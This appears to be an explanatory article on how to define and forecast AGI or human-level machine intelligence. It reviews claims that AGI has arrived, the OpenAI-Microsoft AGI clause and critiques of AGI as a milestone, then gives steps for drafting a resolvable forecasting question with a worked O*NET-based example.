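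A question about when "every" occupation will be automatable sets a separate condition for each one. If each of 1,000 occupations had a 99.9% chance of being automatable by a certain year, and those chances were independent, the chance that all of them would be is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. Real occupations are strongly correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but a single occupation that is hard to automate could still delay the date by decades. Replacing "every" with "at least 95%" removes that sensitivity and usually loses little that anyone cares about.

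### Claims that AGI has arrived

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued in a Nature comment in February 2026 that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. Their standard was breadth across many fields with reasonable depth in each. They rejected requiring perfection or mastery of everything, because no individual person meets that requirement either.

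This responds to the Levels of AGI grid, which compares a machine with a different specialist on every task. It doesn't show that HLMI has arrived, since that requires machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone could agree with Chen and his co-authors about every existing model and still not expect HLMI until 2042.

A small poll suggests that theirs is a minority view but not a fringe one. Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and 22.3% said AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Another 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% within three to five. In total, about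 two-thirds said AGI already exists or will within five years, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a central date of 2050. The poll is too small, and its recruitment too unclear, to show what researchers in general believe. Its definition also doesn't specify how many tasks a system must do, so respondents may have applied different thresholds.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra led to a similar argument. OpenAI announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in September 2026 that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized claims about language models, also disputed that Astra is AGI. OpenAI's statement was about a benchmark and Marcus's was about AGI, so both could be correct. A perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games would not meet any of the four conditions in the Metaculus question.

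Whether OpenAI had reached AGI once mattered financially to both OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, its rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a declaration that its own board would make. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models built after AGI.

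In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft went further. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue now run to 2030 whatever its technology achieves, up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to the models and products still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Both companies had excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. They started with an undefined term, tried adding a referee, and ended up using calendar dates for the money, which is fairly strong evidence that "AGI" alone makes a bad trigger.

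### Is AGI worth keeping as a milestone?

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that no threshold of capability will bring sudden economic effects. They think the effects depend on how organisations adopt AI, which takes far longer than building it, so knowing when a system becomes AGI would do little to help a government or firm decide what to do next. People may only be able to identify that day long afterwards, if at all. By contrast, everyone could recognise a nuclear test, and its consequences followed directly.

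*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that the term creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things, and that researchers should set more specific goals and let more groups of people help choose them. The paper criticizes AGI as a research goal, not as a forecasting question, but the illusion of agreement is just as harmful in a forecast. The six rows in the table of dates show how easily it arises.

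Genewein and colleagues, who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, also doubt that AGI would bring a single transformative step. They think it may instead bring a series of large changes across science and technology. People with very different expectations about AI can therefore agree that looking for a single date is a mistake.

One reason to keep an existing AGI question, even when a better one is available, is that replacing it would end a series of comparable answers. AI Impacts has asked about HLMI in the same words since 2016, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 by the end of 2024. That drop is useful evidence of how much researchers have changed their minds, whatever HLMI would look like. It also counts against the suspicion that experts always place human-level AI a fixed number of years away, a pattern that Sarma and colleagues mention but say rests on limited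 data.

Some decisions also depend on how broad AI's abilities are. A country planning its schools or pensions can't prepare for each automated task separately, so it needs some idea of when machines might do most kinds of work. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts to develop planning scenarios, without relying on a precise date.

The critics are right that safety rules should not wait for AGI, because dangerous abilities in hacking or biology could appear well before it under any definition. Sarma and colleagues suggest more concrete signals for revisiting plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. The second signal still needs a rule for what counts as half. A sensible compromise is to keep one or two AGI questions with fixed wording as a record of opinion, and to base decisions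 on narrower questions.

### Drafting the question

1. Write down the decision that the forecast will inform, and pick the stage that matters for it. A security agency usually needs capability, an employment ministry needs deployment or later. Keep the stages in separate questions.

2. Replace "human-level" with a list of tasks, a comparison group and a pass mark. Specify the harness, the time allowed and the maximum cost. State whether physical work counts.

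3. Forecast each condition separately before combining them. Delete any condition that would delay the date for reasons nobody cares about. If one condition is much slower than the rest, give it its own question.

4. Name the person or body who decides, the evidence they may use and the last date for it. Then decide what happens if a benchmark closes or nobody runs the test. If the answer in that case is "no", the forecast partly measures whether anyone paid for a test.

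5. Try the wording on existing systems. Give two people the same evidence about GPT-6 Astra and ask each to resolve the question alone. If they disagree, find the word responsible and rewrite it.

6. Ask half the forecasters for a year and the other half for a probability, and publish both results. Ask whether the event will happen at all separately from when it will happen.

The question "Will AI reach human level at office work by 2030?" leaves open whether 2030 itself is included, whether one system has to do all the work, which humans it must match, and whether a demonstration inside a company counts or offices must be able to buy the product. It also leaves nobody responsible for deciding the answer. Two forecasters with the same expectations about AI may therefore interpret the question differently and answer 20% and 90%.

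Here is a version that someone could resolve.

**Will an AI system first sold to the public before 1 January 2031 pass the following test by 30 June 2031?**

- *Tasks.* A named testing institute draws 200 non-physical tasks at random from O*NET, the US database of occupations, as it stood on 1 January 2027. It includes only tasks that one person can finish within 40 hours, and writes a concrete assignment for each.
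- *Comparison.* For each task, the institute pays one person with at least three years' experience in the occupation. The person and the system get the same instructions, files, software and deadline.
- *Grading.* Three other members of the occupation compare the two results without knowing which is which. The system succeeds if at least two of them judge its work to be as good or better.
- *Pass mark.* The system succeeds on at least 180 tasks, without human help, and costs no more in total than the people did. It must then do so again on 200 new tasks.
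- *Resolution.* The institute publishes the results and its decision is final. If it tests no system, the question is void.

The second round makes a lucky pass unlikely. A system whose true success rate is 85% would reach 180 out of 200 about 3% of the time. If ten such systems took the test once each, the chance that at least one passed would be nearly one in four. With two rounds, that chance would fall to well under 1%.

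Each round would cost $156,000 in wages if the tasks take ten hours on average and everyone earns $60 an hour, with $120,000 going to the workers and $36,000 to 600 one-hour gradings. A sponsor has to commit those funds before forecasting starts, or the question will probably end up void. The 40-hour limit leaves out long projects and much of management, so a "yes" would mean that AI can do a large range of bounded office tasks. The question's title should state this and avoid the term "AGI".

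A question for 2031 should also have a companion that resolves sooner, so that forecasters can find out whether their forecasts of progress are too fast or too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered such a question in the spring of 2026. It used a measure from METR, a research organisation that rates software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them. The panel predicted the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed and more than seven months before the end of the year, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.
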